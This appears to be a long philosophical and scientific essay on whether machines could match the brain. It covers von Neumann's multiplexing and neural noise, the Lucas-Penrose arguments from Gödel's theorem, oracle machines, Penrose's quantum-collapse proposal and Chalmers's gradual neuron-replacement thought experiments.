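Von Neumann found a method, multiplexing, that needs fewer components. It replaces each line with a bundle of parallel lines. If at least 93% of the lines are active, the bundle means "yes", and if at most 7% are active, it means "no". Anything in between is a malfunction. One layer of elements performs the computation and further layers restore the signal. If 10% of the lines in a bundle are wrong, one layer of perfect majority elements reduces that to about 2.8%, and a second reduces it to about 0.2%.

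The restoring layers need the lines to be thoroughly mixed, because otherwise one wrong line could split into three that all go to the same majority element and make its output wrong. Permanent wiring can do the mixing. Von Neumann suggested, without proving that it would work, numbering the lines in binary and moving the last digit of each number to the front to get the line's new position. In a bundle of eight, line 011 would go to position 101.

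Von Neumann's multiplexing method can work only if its two-input elements err less than about 1.07% of the time. He used an error rate of 0.5% in his calculations.

| Lines in a bundle | Probability of a malfunction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 × 10⁻² |
| 5,000 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

A computer with 2,500 tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 lines to run for eight hours between errors. The same calculation gives about 28,000 lines for a brain that goes 10,000 years between serious errors. Making the brain vastly more dependable than the computer only doubles the size of the bundles, because the chance of failure falls steeply as they grow.

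Each bundle needs three elements per line, so 20,000 lines require 60,000 elements to do the work of one. If each element were a whole neuron, the brain's 86 billion neurons could do the work of only about 1.4 million perfect ones. Von Neumann allowed for about 10¹³ elements by counting parts of neurons separately, and on that assumption he thought this much redundancy was not unreasonable. But he doubted that the brain follows such a rigid plan. His result is still useful for the general comparison because it provides one design that keeps errors under control, whether or not the brain uses it.

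Mathematicians later found exact noise limits for formulas, which are circuits where each element sends its output to only one other. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (2007) gives the limit for elements with two inputs. Tan, Ho and Chuang (2023), in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise*, list the results for elements with odd numbers of inputs, including a general equation by Evans and Schulman.

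| Inputs to each element | Highest error rate that formulas can tolerate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 16.7% |
| 5 | 23.3% |
| 7 | 27.1% |
| 1,001 | About 48% |

A neuron typically has thousands of inputs. It isn't a majority element, but the table shows that von Neumann's low limits came largely from his choice of elements and method. Tan and colleagues also found that two-input elements can tolerate error rates of up to 16.7% if their signals can take three values instead of two, with one reserved for reporting an error.

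Tolerating noise also takes time, because signals must pass through more layers of elements. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) explains a proof by Evans and Schulman of the minimum number of layers needed. If an element is equally likely to corrupt a 0 and a 1, it passes on at most (1 − 2ε)² of the information about an input, where ε is its error rate. For a function of many inputs, a circuit of three-input elements with a 1% error rate must therefore have at least about 4% more layers than a perfect circuit could have. With a 10% error rate it must have at least 68% more, and actual circuits may need far more than these minimums.

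All these results assume that errors follow stable probabilities and that elements err independently. So von Neumann's "unreliable components" are reliable in the sense used here. Von Neumann admitted that a constant error rate was unrealistic, since a neuron's rate probably depends on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. A brain could still control its errors if the rates varied within limits, but he didn't attempt the more complicated proof.

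### How noisy neurons are

How noisy a neuron is depends on which part of it one measures. In 1995, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski reported injecting the same electric current repeatedly into neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was steady, the spikes came at different times on different trials, but when it fluctuated as the input from other neurons does, their timing varied by less than a millisecond. So the mechanism that generates spikes can be quite precise, and much of the variation in a living brain must come from elsewhere.

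Much of the unreliability of the brain's components comes from the synapses. At many synapses, a spike triggers the release of neurotransmitter less than half the time. Von Neumann's limits on component error would make thinking impossible if they applied to single synapses, but they don't, because a neuron combines many inputs. Suppose each synapse releases neurotransmitter 30% of the time, independently of the others, and the neuron has to distinguish 100 arriving spikes from 20. On average, 100 spikes produce 30 releases and 20 spikes produce 6. A neuron that fired after 14 or more releases would be wrong less than once in 3,000 times in either case.

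McCulloch cited an earlier measurement by Verveen, who found that the threshold of nerve fibres six thousandths of a millimetre thick fluctuated by about 1%. McCulloch expected much larger fluctuations in thinner fibres, and he thought noise alone should set off spikes in the finest branches. The connections aren't exact either. When he asked neuroanatomists how many axons go completely astray, their estimates ranged from 2% to 10%.

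Von Neumann also worried about errors that affect many neurons at once. According to *The Stability of Biological Systems*, he used to ask how he could still think, talk and walk after three glasses of whiskey or three cups of coffee, which he knew were enough to change the thresholds of his neurons. Taking a majority vote among neurons doesn't help if the drink has caused the same error in all of them. A network can avoid some of these errors by comparing the activity of different cells. If whiskey makes the cells for the left and right sides of a scene equally sluggish, the cells for the brighter side can still produce more spikes. McCulloch reports that he and his colleague Manuel Blum worked out how to design networks that give the same answer when all their thresholds shift together.

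### McCulloch's better neurons

McCulloch says that von Neumann was unhappy with his proof because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain, and far too many of them. To reduce mistakes to one in a million with elements that err once in 200 times, it took a layer of 5,000 elements, followed by two more layers of 5,000 to restore the signal. McCulloch estimated that each function would still go wrong about once every quarter of an hour.

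He blamed the two-input elements. If each neuron receives every line in both bundles, its output can depend on all of them instead of one from each. According to McCulloch, his colleague Leo Verbeek showed that only ten neurons per layer could then achieve the same one in a million. Ten neurons with twenty inputs each have 200 connections, while 5,000 two-input neurons have 10,000, so this design needs fewer connections as well as fewer neurons. It also fits real neurons, which have thousands of synapses, much better than von Neumann's design does.

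Ten neurons that all compute the same thing are still wasteful. McCulloch compares this to repeating a message over a bad telephone line, when a good code would need less repetition. Jack Cowan and Shmuel Winograd extended coding to computation by spreading several functions over each layer, so that one neuron contributes to different functions at different times. In such a network, McCulloch says, asking what one neuron does is like asking what the third letter of English words does. This may be why scientists find it hard to assign jobs to single neurons, but it also makes the general comparison harder to apply. Engineers who wanted to replace a neuron would have to reproduce its response to every combination of inputs, because they couldn't work out from a single job which responses mattered.

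### A code that tolerates lost signals

The brain may also avoid errors by representing numbers differently. An ordinary computer represents 150 in binary as 10010110, and losing the first 1 turns it into 22. Von Neumann observed that nerves usually represent the strength of a stimulus by the frequency of their spikes, generally between 50 and 200 a second. If a nerve loses one spike out of 100, the message changes by only 1%.

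This code is statistical, because the message depends on the overall pattern of spikes and not on any particular one. Von Neumann said that the brain had exchanged arithmetical precision for logical reliability. A long calculation on a computer would be ruined if it had only two or three decimal digits of precision, because each step would magnify earlier errors. He concluded that the brain must use fewer steps in sequence, and pointed out that the retina reorganises an image with only three synapses in a row.

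However, a statistical code is slow. Someone listening to the nerve for a tenth of a second will count only about ten spikes, so losing one changes the message by 10%. People recognise a face in a fraction of a second, so the brain probably can't rely on counting the spikes of single neurons. It could count spikes across many neurons, much as multiplexing does. It might also use the exact timing of spikes, which Mainen and Sejnowski's results suggest is possible, but then a lost spike could matter more. Von Neumann suggested that relationships between the spikes in different fibres might also carry information.

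### What dependable parts leave out

Computer engineers mostly chose dependable parts over von Neumann's methods. According to a contributor to the forum thread *Von Neumann's critique of automata theory and logic*, they improved the hardware until the noise became negligible. Many computers also correct errors in their memory. A common scheme adds eight check digits to every sixty-four digits of data, which is enough to correct any single wrong digit. This requires far less extra hardware than multiplexing, but it protects only stored data, not calculations.

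A brain or a machine can be dependable even if its parts are noisy, but dependable parts don't give a machine any capacity that its arrangement lacks. Multiplexing a circuit that adds wrongly because of a wiring mistake makes it give the same wrong answers more consistently. McCulloch and Pitts proved that a network exists for any behaviour people can specify, but somebody still has to specify the behaviour or find the network by training. Current AI systems give wrong answers even though their chips hardly ever make errors.

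A machine with perfect parts could lack the brain's ability to keep working after damage. Shannon pointed out that a brain often works remarkably well after losing a large part of its tissue, while one wrong connection in a computer of his time would typically produce gibberish. This ability comes from how the parts are organised, and engineers who trust their parts have less reason to design for it.

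### Whether noise does useful work

A critic might accept all this and still argue that some abilities need noise, so a machine with perfect parts would lack them. Noise can help a neuron detect weak signals. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage rises 15 millivolts above rest, and a faint sound raises it by only 12. Without noise, the neuron never responds to the sound. If noise typically shifts the voltage by 3 millivolts either way, the neuron will exceed its threshold about 16% of the time when the sound is present and almost never when it is absent. In a group of 100 such neurons, about 16 will fire when the sound is present, and the animal can hear it. Too much noise spoils the effect, because noise of 15 millivolts would make about 16 of the neurons fire even in silence.

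In 1999, David Russell, Lon Wilkens and Frank Moss reported that paddlefish, which find plankton by sensing its weak electric fields, detected prey over a wider range when the experimenters added a moderate amount of electrical noise to the water. This is good evidence that noise can improve perception, though it doesn't show that the noise inside a human brain helps us think.

Noise may also help with search and competition. A hiker in fog who only walks uphill will stop on the first small hill, but may find the mountain by sometimes taking a random step. In matching pennies, one player wins if both coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. A player who follows a recognisable pattern will lose to an observant opponent, so it is best to choose at random.

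None of this counts against machines, because a computer can have a source of chance, such as Turing's roulette wheel or radium. The hiker's problem requires only pseudo-random numbers, which come from a fixed formula but look random. In matching pennies, an opponent who discovered the formula and its starting number would win every time, so the machine might need real chance. Adding noise to a component is generally easier than removing it.

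A harder problem is knowing which variation is noise. McCulloch mentioned recordings from single fibres in a cat's spinal cord in which the voltage fluctuated by about 10% of its resting value. He said nobody could tell how much of this was noise and how much was useful interaction between the fibres. If some of it carried information, an artificial fibre with random noise of the same size would look right on a recording but lose that information.

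## Whether the mind does anything a Turing machine cannot

A digital computer can do only what some Turing machine can do, and a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 implies that no Turing machine can prove every truth of arithmetic. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose have argued that, for any such machine, human mathematicians can recognize a truth it cannot prove. If they are right, no digital computer could have all our cognitive capacities, which would leave open whether another kind of machine could.

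### Gödel's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements, called theorems, from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. An inconsistent system is useless because, by the ordinary rules of logic, a contradiction implies every statement. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove every arithmetical truth.

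Gödel's proof turns statements into numbers. Suppose the symbol "0" has the code 1 and "=" has the code 2. The codes for "0 = 0" are then 1, 2 and 1, and using them as exponents of the first three prime numbers gives 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90. We can recover the statement by factorising 90. Whole proofs get numbers in a similar way, so "this is a proof of that" becomes a relation between two numbers, which arithmetic can express. Gödel used this to construct a statement G that amounts to the claim that no number is the code of a proof of G.

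Suppose the system could prove G. The proof would have a number, and by checking that number the system could also prove that G has a proof. This is the negation of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since G is the statement that the system cannot prove G, G is true.

The system can carry out this reasoning about itself, so it can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem.

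Benacerraf (1967), in *God, the Devil, and Godel*, explains that every formal system has a Turing machine that prints all its theorems and nothing else, and that every theorem-proving Turing machine has a matching formal system. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it will never print its own Gödel sentence.

### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argued as follows:

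1. A machine that works by definite rules corresponds to a formal system, and it can produce as true only the theorems of that system.
2. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it cannot produce its Gödel sentence as true.
3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a human mind can do.

Lucas needs to show only that for each machine there is at least one thing a mind can do and the machine can't. He expected machines to outdo people in nearly every other respect, so the success of AI systems in proving new theorems doesn't refute him.

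An obvious reply is to give the machine the missing sentence as an extra axiom. Newman went further at the 1949 discussion with Turing and others in Manchester. He pointed out that a definite rule generates these sentences, so a machine could generate them too. Lucas answers that a machine with the extra axiom, or even with Newman's rule, is a different machine with its own Gödel sentence. Turing had also objected in 1950 that we can triumph over only one machine at a time, and that another machine might be cleverer. Lucas replies that anyone who thinks the mind is a machine must think it is some particular machine, so he only has to show that it isn't whichever one they choose.

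These replies are good, but they all assume that a person can see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true.

### Can we know that we are consistent?

Gödel's theorem shows only that a system's Gödel sentence is true if the system is consistent. In 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in the system from which Gottlob Frege had hoped to derive arithmetic. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, which states that it has no proof in the system and is therefore false. Anyone who had claimed before 1902 to "see" the truth of the Gödel sentence for Frege's system would have been wrong.

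The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the machine can prove, as well as we can, that if it is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. Benacerraf makes the point with a machine called Maud. Neither Maud nor Lucas can derive Maud's Gödel sentence from Maud's axioms. Lucas can argue for the sentence informally, but Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent Maud from doing the same.

So Lucas has to know that the machine is consistent, and if it is supposed to model his own mind, he has to know that he himself is consistent. Putnam suggested that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that we contradict ourselves by mistake, not as a policy. An inconsistent formal system can prove any statement, whereas we refuse to assert most things and withdraw a statement when we find that it contradicts another. He added that we have to assume our own consistency for thought to be possible.

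However, people who try to be consistent don't always succeed. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Lucas also considers a machine with a hidden contradiction that rejects any argument that would expose it, and he says that a person who did this would be irrational. But people had good reason to reject Zeno's argument that Achilles can never overtake a tortoise long before they could say which step was wrong.

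Turing had already given a different answer in a 1947 lecture, saying that if we expect a machine to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent. Gödel's theorem limits machines that never assert anything false, and Turing thought it unfair to hold a machine to that standard when mathematicians make mistakes themselves. According to Copeland's *The Mathematical Objection* (2008), Turing regarded such mistakes as an unavoidable result of the ability to find new methods.

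Lucas claims that a fallible machine that corrected itself would still be subject to Gödel's results, but Putnam and the computer scientist Mark Gold showed in 1965 how much such machines can do. For example, a machine could assert the Gödel sentence of any system it is given, then search for a proof of that sentence and withdraw the assertion if it finds one. The assertion is true and never withdrawn if the system is consistent, and the machine eventually corrects its mistake if the system is inconsistent. Nobody can tell in general whether the machine's latest answer is final, but the same is true of a mathematician's latest answer.

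Turing also emphasised learning. A machine that changes its own instructions becomes, in effect, a different Turing machine with a different Gödel sentence. Copeland suggests that Turing would have applied this to people, so that a mind at each stage of its development is equivalent to a different machine. But learning alone doesn't avoid the problem. Gödel observed that if a series of ever better machines is developed according to a mechanical plan, one machine could do the work of the whole series. Turing's answer therefore depends more on allowing mistakes than on learning.

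### What follows from Gödel's theorem

Benacerraf worked out a more rigorous version of Lucas's argument and reached a weaker conclusion. Three things cannot all be true of a Turing machine and me:

- The machine can prove everything I can prove.
- I can prove that I can prove everything the machine can.
- I can prove that the machine's system includes arithmetic.

If I were a Turing machine, knew which program I ran, and knew that everything I could prove was true, I could prove that the machine is consistent. The machine could then prove it too, and so, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, would be inconsistent. But I might be a Turing machine with a program too complicated for me to identify as my own. Benacerraf says that such a machine could not obey Socrates's instruction to know itself.

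Gödel held a similar view. According to Copeland, he thought there might be a theorem-proving machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition, and that people might discover it by experience but couldn't prove it was equivalent. To conclude that the mind isn't a machine, he also had to assume that the human mind can settle every mathematical question. Turing had remarked in 1950 that nobody had proved that the limits on machines don't apply to the human intellect.

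The record of human mathematics doesn't prove that the mind can do something a Turing machine can't, either. In 2024 an international group finished working out which five-state, two-symbol Turing machines eventually halt when started on a blank tape. The problem had taken decades, and the group didn't know how to settle some of the six-state machines. This is compatible with Gödel's optimism, since someone may find new methods, but it isn't evidence that human insight can settle every case.

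### Penrose's two arguments

Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In one version, he supposes that mathematicians use some mechanical procedure A to establish that computations never stop. Given the numbers *q* and *n*, A halts only if the *q*th computation runs forever on input *n*.

Suppose we give A the same number twice. Running A on *n* and *n* is a computation on *n*, so it appears in the list of computations, say in position *k*. When *n* is *k*, A's run is therefore the *k*th computation on input *k*. If this run halted, A would have established that the same run goes on forever, which is impossible if A is sound (never wrong). So the run goes on forever, which we have just worked out but A will never establish.

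Penrose concludes that mathematicians don't use a *knowably* sound algorithm to find out what is true. This is more careful than Lucas's conclusion, because it allows for an algorithm that is unsound or that we could never know to be sound. Penrose thinks neither is plausible. A proof persuades us because we can reduce every step to something simple and obvious, so he doubts that mathematics depends on obscure rules that nobody could understand. But a step can be obvious even if the brain processes that make it seem so are too complicated for anyone to follow.

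Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, finds a second argument in Penrose's book much more interesting. Suppose a mathematician learns that a formal system F captures all her reasoning. She is certain that her reasoning is sound, so she concludes that F is sound, and that it remains sound if she adds the statement that F captures all her reasoning. She can then see that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But the enlarged system can't prove that sentence, even though it captures everything she can work out once she knows that F captures her reasoning. Penrose infers that F doesn't capture all her reasoning.

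Chalmers blames the contradiction on the assumption that she knows she is sound. Benacerraf had found much the same problem in an appendix to his own paper. Let K be the sentence "I cannot prove K", and suppose I know that everything I can prove is true. If I could prove K, then K would be true, so I couldn't prove it. Therefore I can't prove K. But that is what K says, so I have just proved K.

This contradiction would arise even for an immaterial soul that claimed to know its own soundness in this way, because the derivation doesn't assume that the mind is a machine. A defender of Lucas could reply that no single notion of proof covers everything a person can establish. But then "I am consistent" has no single meaning either, and Lucas's argument needs it to have one. The premise that we are consistent and can know it seems too strong for any mind, mechanical or not.

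### Narrow and wide mechanism

Even if Lucas's argument worked, it would refute less than he claims. He says it proves mechanism false, but by "machine" he means something that follows definite rules, with chance allowed only between set options. He accepts that people might one day build a mind from very complicated systems of valves and relays, and says only that it would no longer be a machine "within the meaning of the act". Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, explains that he intended to show that minds are not Turing machines.

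In 2000 Copeland named two views that people often confuse. Narrow mechanism is the view that the mind is a machine that some Turing machine can imitate, while wide mechanism allows that the mind may be a machine that no Turing machine can imitate. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, if Lucas is right, no machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans can be built, even in principle. That follows only if both narrow and wide mechanism are false.

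Penrose rejects narrow mechanism, but his view allows for Chalmers's suggestion that an artificial system might use the same physical process as the brain. The computer scientist John McCarthy, who disagreed with much of Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind*, summarized Penrose's view in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy 1995) as the claim that nobody can construct an artificial mind *without new physics*.

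| Author | Could a digital computer match a human mathematician? | Could another kind of machine? |
|---|---|---|
| Lucas | No | No, if it works by definite rules |
| Penrose | No | Perhaps, by using non-computable physics |
| Gödel | Not if people can in principle settle every mathematical question | He thought the brain was a computing machine connected with a spirit |
| Benacerraf | Possibly, but we might be unable to identify the program | He leaves open what else counts as a machine |
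| Turing | Yes, if it can learn and make mistakes | No need for one |
| Copeland | An open question | An open question |

### Oracle machines

Turing gave the formal example of a machine that goes beyond Turing machines in his 1938 doctoral thesis. Copeland explains how it works in *Turing's O-machines, Searle, Penrose and the Brain*. An oracle machine is a Turing machine with an extra component, the oracle, that answers yes-or-no questions of a kind that no Turing machine can answer in every case. The machine writes a question on its tape between two markers and enters a special state. The oracle then puts the machine into one state for yes or another for no, and the program continues. Turing didn't say how an oracle might work.

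Suppose the oracle can determine whether any given Turing machine will halt. Goldbach's conjecture, which was unproved when Turing wrote, says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. We could write a program that checks 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halts if it finds an exception. An ordinary computer running this program might search forever without settling the question. The oracle machine could settle it with a single query, because the conjecture is true if the program never halts and false if it does.

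An oracle machine works step by step under a finite program, so a brain that was an oracle machine would still be a mechanism. Copeland argues that functionalism could be true of such a brain, since the description of an oracle machine doesn't specify what the oracle is made of. He also argues that Searle's Chinese room argument doesn't apply to it, because a man with pencil and paper couldn't carry out the oracle's operations. But Searle could give the man an oracle to use, and the man presumably still wouldn't understand Chinese.

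Wide mechanism therefore protects the general conclusion that some machine could have our capacities. If the brain contained a lawful component that worked as an oracle, a device with a similar component might match the brain even if no digital computer could. The argument from mechanisms in general would still need its third premise, that something else could do what the oracle does.

Wide mechanism is a weaker defence against Penrose's own argument, which he accepts applies almost unchanged to oracle machines. A machine with an oracle for ordinary halting problems can't always tell which machines of its own kind will halt. A machine with a more powerful oracle could, but it would have the same difficulty with its own kind, and so on without end. Penrose suggests that the mind might not correspond to any of these levels. Copeland points out that mathematicians have found classes of problems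 between the levels, too hard for a Turing machine but easier than the general halting problem. But the argument seems to apply to machines with oracles for those problems too. Since it rules out so many kinds of machine as models of the mind, the argument is more likely to contain a mistake than to show what the brain is.

### Could anyone build one?

A hypercomputer is a machine that can compute functions that no Turing machine can. No known physical device is one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is an open empirical question whether the laws of physics allow such machines.

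Copeland and Sylvan, in *Beyond the Universal Turing Machine*, describe imaginary machines that can do things no Turing machine can. One of them, an accumulator machine, represents numbers as quantities of something like electric charge and adds them exactly, however many decimal places they have. A Turing machine can't do this for all real numbers, but it can approximate the sum as closely as anyone likes. An accumulator would have an advantage only if it could use unlimited precision, which a noisy brain probably couldn't.

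Another example is a machine that receives the digits of an uncomputable number from outside and doubles each one as it arrives. No Turing machine alone could produce the same results. Brains also receive information continually, so Copeland and Sylvan are right that we shouldn't compare brains only with isolated machines. But an ordinary computer given the same input could double the digits just as well.

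Random components don't help either. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved in 1956 that if a machine with fair coin tosses can reliably compute a function, a machine without them can compute it too.

Even if someone built an oracle, it would be hard to recognise. If its answer was that a program halts, we could eventually confirm this by running the program, but no finite run could confirm that a program never halts. An ordinary computer with a stored list could also give any finite set of the oracle's answers. The best evidence for an oracle would therefore be a well-tested physical theory that predicted non-computable behaviour, and no such theory exists for the conditions inside a brain.

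### Quantum effects in neurons

Penrose wants new physics because standard quantum effects in the brain wouldn't let it compute anything a Turing machine cannot. Copeland notes that the standard quantum version of a Turing machine computes only the functions that an ordinary one can. A quantum computer may still solve some problems much faster.

In quantum mechanics, a particle can be in a superposition, or combination, of two positions. Penrose proposes that gravity makes a superposition collapse into one of them after a time of about

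ħ/*E*

where ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics and *E* measures the gravitational difference between the two arrangements of matter. A larger difference makes the collapse faster. He suggests that the outcome isn't merely random but depends on something non-computable. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he located the process in microtubules, which are tiny protein tubes inside cells. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland attacked the proposal, and Penrose and Hameroff replied that their criticisms were misleading and partly wrong about the facts.

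One dispute is about how long the superpositions could last. In 2002, Hameroff and two colleagues answered Tegmark's estimate of 10⁻¹³ seconds with a calculation that gave 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds, which is at least a hundred million times longer but still shorter than a spike. They suggested that conditions inside cells might extend the time further. Both figures come from calculations, not measurements in a living brain.

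Experimenters have measured some related effects:

- In 2021 Sandro Donadi and colleagues reported a search for the faint radiation that gravitational collapse should produce in its simplest form. Their detector, under a mountain in Italy, found too little, which ruled out that form but not every version of Penrose's idea.
- In 2024 Nathan Babcock, Philip Kurian and colleagues reported that microtubules in solution re-emitted a larger share of absorbed ultraviolet light than their separate proteins did. This suggests that many molecules emit light collectively, but the emission is over within billionths of a second.
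- Also in 2024, Sana Khan, Michael Wiest and colleagues gave rats a drug that stabilises microtubules. Under anaesthetic gas, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex of turning themselves upright.

In a 2025 review, Wiest argued that evidence of this kind supports a quantum theory of consciousness. The rat experiment is some evidence that microtubules are involved in anaesthesia, but microtubules also carry materials around the cell and help maintain its shape, so the drug could have worked without any quantum effect on thinking. None of these experiments tested whether a collapse has a non-computable outcome. Without such outcomes, a brain could compute nothing that a Turing machine couldn't, even if it contained many long-lasting superpositions.

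## Whether something else can do a neuron's job

Even if a Turing machine could compute everything a brain computes, the brain's parts might still be irreplaceable. A neuron works at a particular speed, in warm salty fluid, among other living cells, and a substitute would have to work there too. The third premise of the case from mechanisms in general is that some other mechanism could make the same contribution as a neuron. Philosophers often consider this possibility by imagining surgeons who replace a brain's neurons one at a time.

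### One neuron at a time

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) describes surgeons replacing a neuron with a silicon chip. Tiny converters on the chip turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, the chip calculates what the neuron would have done, and other converters turn the result back into signals that the neighbouring cells can use. The surgeons then replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange digital signals directly, so they need no converters between them. As the block of chips grows, it needs converters only at its edges. If glial cells, the brain's other main type of cell, also affect the processing, the surgeons replace those too.

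If every chip responds exactly as its neuron would have, the patient's behaviour cannot change at any stage, because the muscles keep receiving the same signals. This follows from the stipulation that the chips have the right inputs and outputs, not from a discovery about chips. The patient also keeps any capacity that consists in what a person can do, such as reciting a telephone number learned the day before. It takes further argument to show that the patient still understands what the number is for, or experiences anything while reciting it.

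Pylyshyn (1980), in *The 'causal power' of machines*, used the idea against Searle. If meaning depends on causal powers that parts with the same function may not share, then someone whose neurons were replaced with chips that did the same job would probably keep talking as before, but would gradually stop meaning anything. Other people would still hear words, but to the speaker they would be noises that circuits made. Pylyshyn found it astonishing that anyone would believe this. He also challenged Searle to say which level of the brain's material matters, such as cells, proteins or atoms, because other materials could simulate whichever level he named.

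The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a version in which Otto has a disease that destroys his neurons, and surgeons install artificial ones that Searle controls by radio from the Chinese room. When Otto's other neurons stimulate an artificial one, a light comes on in the room. Searle looks up what to do and works some switches, and the artificial neuron releases its chemical. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more of the brain. If Otto speaks Chinese, Searle doesn't learn the language by doing this, but Searle's ignorance seems to have little to do with whether Otto still understands it. Anyone who thinks that Otto's understanding disappears should be able to say roughly when.

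### Would experience survive?

Chalmers argues that a patient whose neurons were replaced one by one with silicon chips would still have experiences. If the patient ended up experiencing nothing, experience must have disappeared during the replacement, either suddenly or gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing one neuron would end a rich visual scene, and the surgeons could switch the scene on and off by swapping that neuron with its chip. Chalmers finds this hard to believe, because no known basic law of nature has such jumps.

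If experience fades gradually as neurons are replaced, a patient halfway through the replacement, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only faint experiences. At a basketball game, Joe says that the players' uniforms are bright red and yellow, but he experiences only a pale pink. He complains about the noise but hears only a distant rumble. Joe is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Since rational people can generally tell what their experiences are like, Chalmers concludes that experience probably wouldn't fade.

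Searle discussed the same operation in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). Among the outcomes he imagined, the patient's mental life might continue normally, or the patient might become paralysed. In another, the patient is going blind and wants to say so, but hears his own voice say, outside his control, that he sees a red object. Unlike Joe, who has false beliefs about his experience, this patient has true beliefs that cannot affect what he says.

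Chalmers replies that if the patient is paralysed, the chips have failed to do the neurons' job, so the case is irrelevant. He also argues that the blind patient's horror couldn't arise. The remaining neurons are doing what they did before, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done, so nothing in the brain corresponds to the new thought "I'm going blind". This is a good answer unless beliefs can change without a change in how the brain works, which would require a strong kind of dualism. Searle wasn't committed to the bad outcomes, since he had already allowed that a machine made of other materials might think.

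The fading argument doesn't rule out that a silicon brain has different experiences, such as seeing blue where we see red. Chalmers has another argument against that possibility. If the surgeons replace the brain in ten equal steps, at least one step must change the experienced colour noticeably, because ten unnoticeable changes couldn't add up to the difference between red and blue. The surgeons build the chips for that step as a backup circuit beside the living tissue and add a switch between the two. Each time they flip it, the patient's experience of an apple's colour changes. But the patient, who is looking straight at the apple, notices nothing, because the two circuits have the same effects on the rest of the brain.

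Chalmers thinks this is even less believable than Joe's case. He adds that the molecules in our neurons change all the time, so if such details affected experience, the colours we experience might be changing now without our noticing.

Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find the result absurd. If introspection relies on signals that reach the front of the brain, and the switch leaves those signals exactly the same, we should expect introspection to miss the change. Chalmers's evidence that people can tell what they experience comes from people with ordinary brains. Someone who distrusts the reports of a patient whose brain is all silicon may have no reason to trust the reports of a patient whose brain is half silicon.

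In *Artificial Brains and Hybrid Minds*, Schweizer accepts that an artificial brain could have our cognitive structure, but he thinks its experiences would depend on its material. A robot without hormones, for example, would probably have different moods, if it had any. He argues that experiences take place in time and need a physical cause, whereas a computation is an abstraction that takes no time and causes nothing. But when a machine carries out a computation, the process takes time and has physical effects, and Chalmers could say that experience depends on the pattern of those effects. Chalmers admits that his arguments don't prove this, but they show that denying it has consequences that are hard to accept.

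None of this shows that a chip could do what a neuron does. Chalmers considers the objection that silicon couldn't do this, and replies that his principle would then not apply to silicon, because it covers only systems with the same functional organisation. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that the principle could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only neurons, glia and similar materials to have that organisation. So the replacement argument can't support the third premise, because it assumes that premise.

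### What a neuron does besides firing

In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, Rosa Cao (2022) leaves open whether the same organisation would produce the same experience, but argues that a neuron does so many things, by such closely connected means, that hardly anything unlike a neuron could do them all. Her examples include the following.

- **Signals outside the synapses.** Neurons use nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes and can reach cells without a synapse.
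- **Fuel that is also a message.** Cells store energy in a molecule called ATP, but neurons also respond to ATP and to adenosine, one of the things it breaks down into.
- **Cooperation with glia.** Star-shaped glial cells called astrocytes help regulate synapses.
- **Changes to itself.** A neuron that alters its own state also alters how it will respond later, so those changes count as part of its output.
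- **Timing.** The right response at the wrong moment can be the wrong response.

Adenosine illustrates the difficulty. It builds up in the brain while we are awake and makes us sleepy, and coffee keeps us awake by blocking the receptors that detect it. An electronic chip doesn't run on ATP, so it wouldn't produce adenosine as a by-product. Engineers would have to add a supply that released the right amount and a part that responded to coffee and to adenosine from other cells, and each addition would make the chip more like a cell.

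A chip can also be too fast. In the ring of three neurons that kept a digit in mind, each step took five milliseconds, so a spike returned to its starting point every fifteen. If a chip that responds almost instantly replaces one of the neurons, the spike returns after about ten milliseconds. A first neuron that needs twelve milliseconds to recover won't fire when the spike returns, and the digit is lost. An engineer can fix this by adding a delay to the chip, but has to know that the timing matters.

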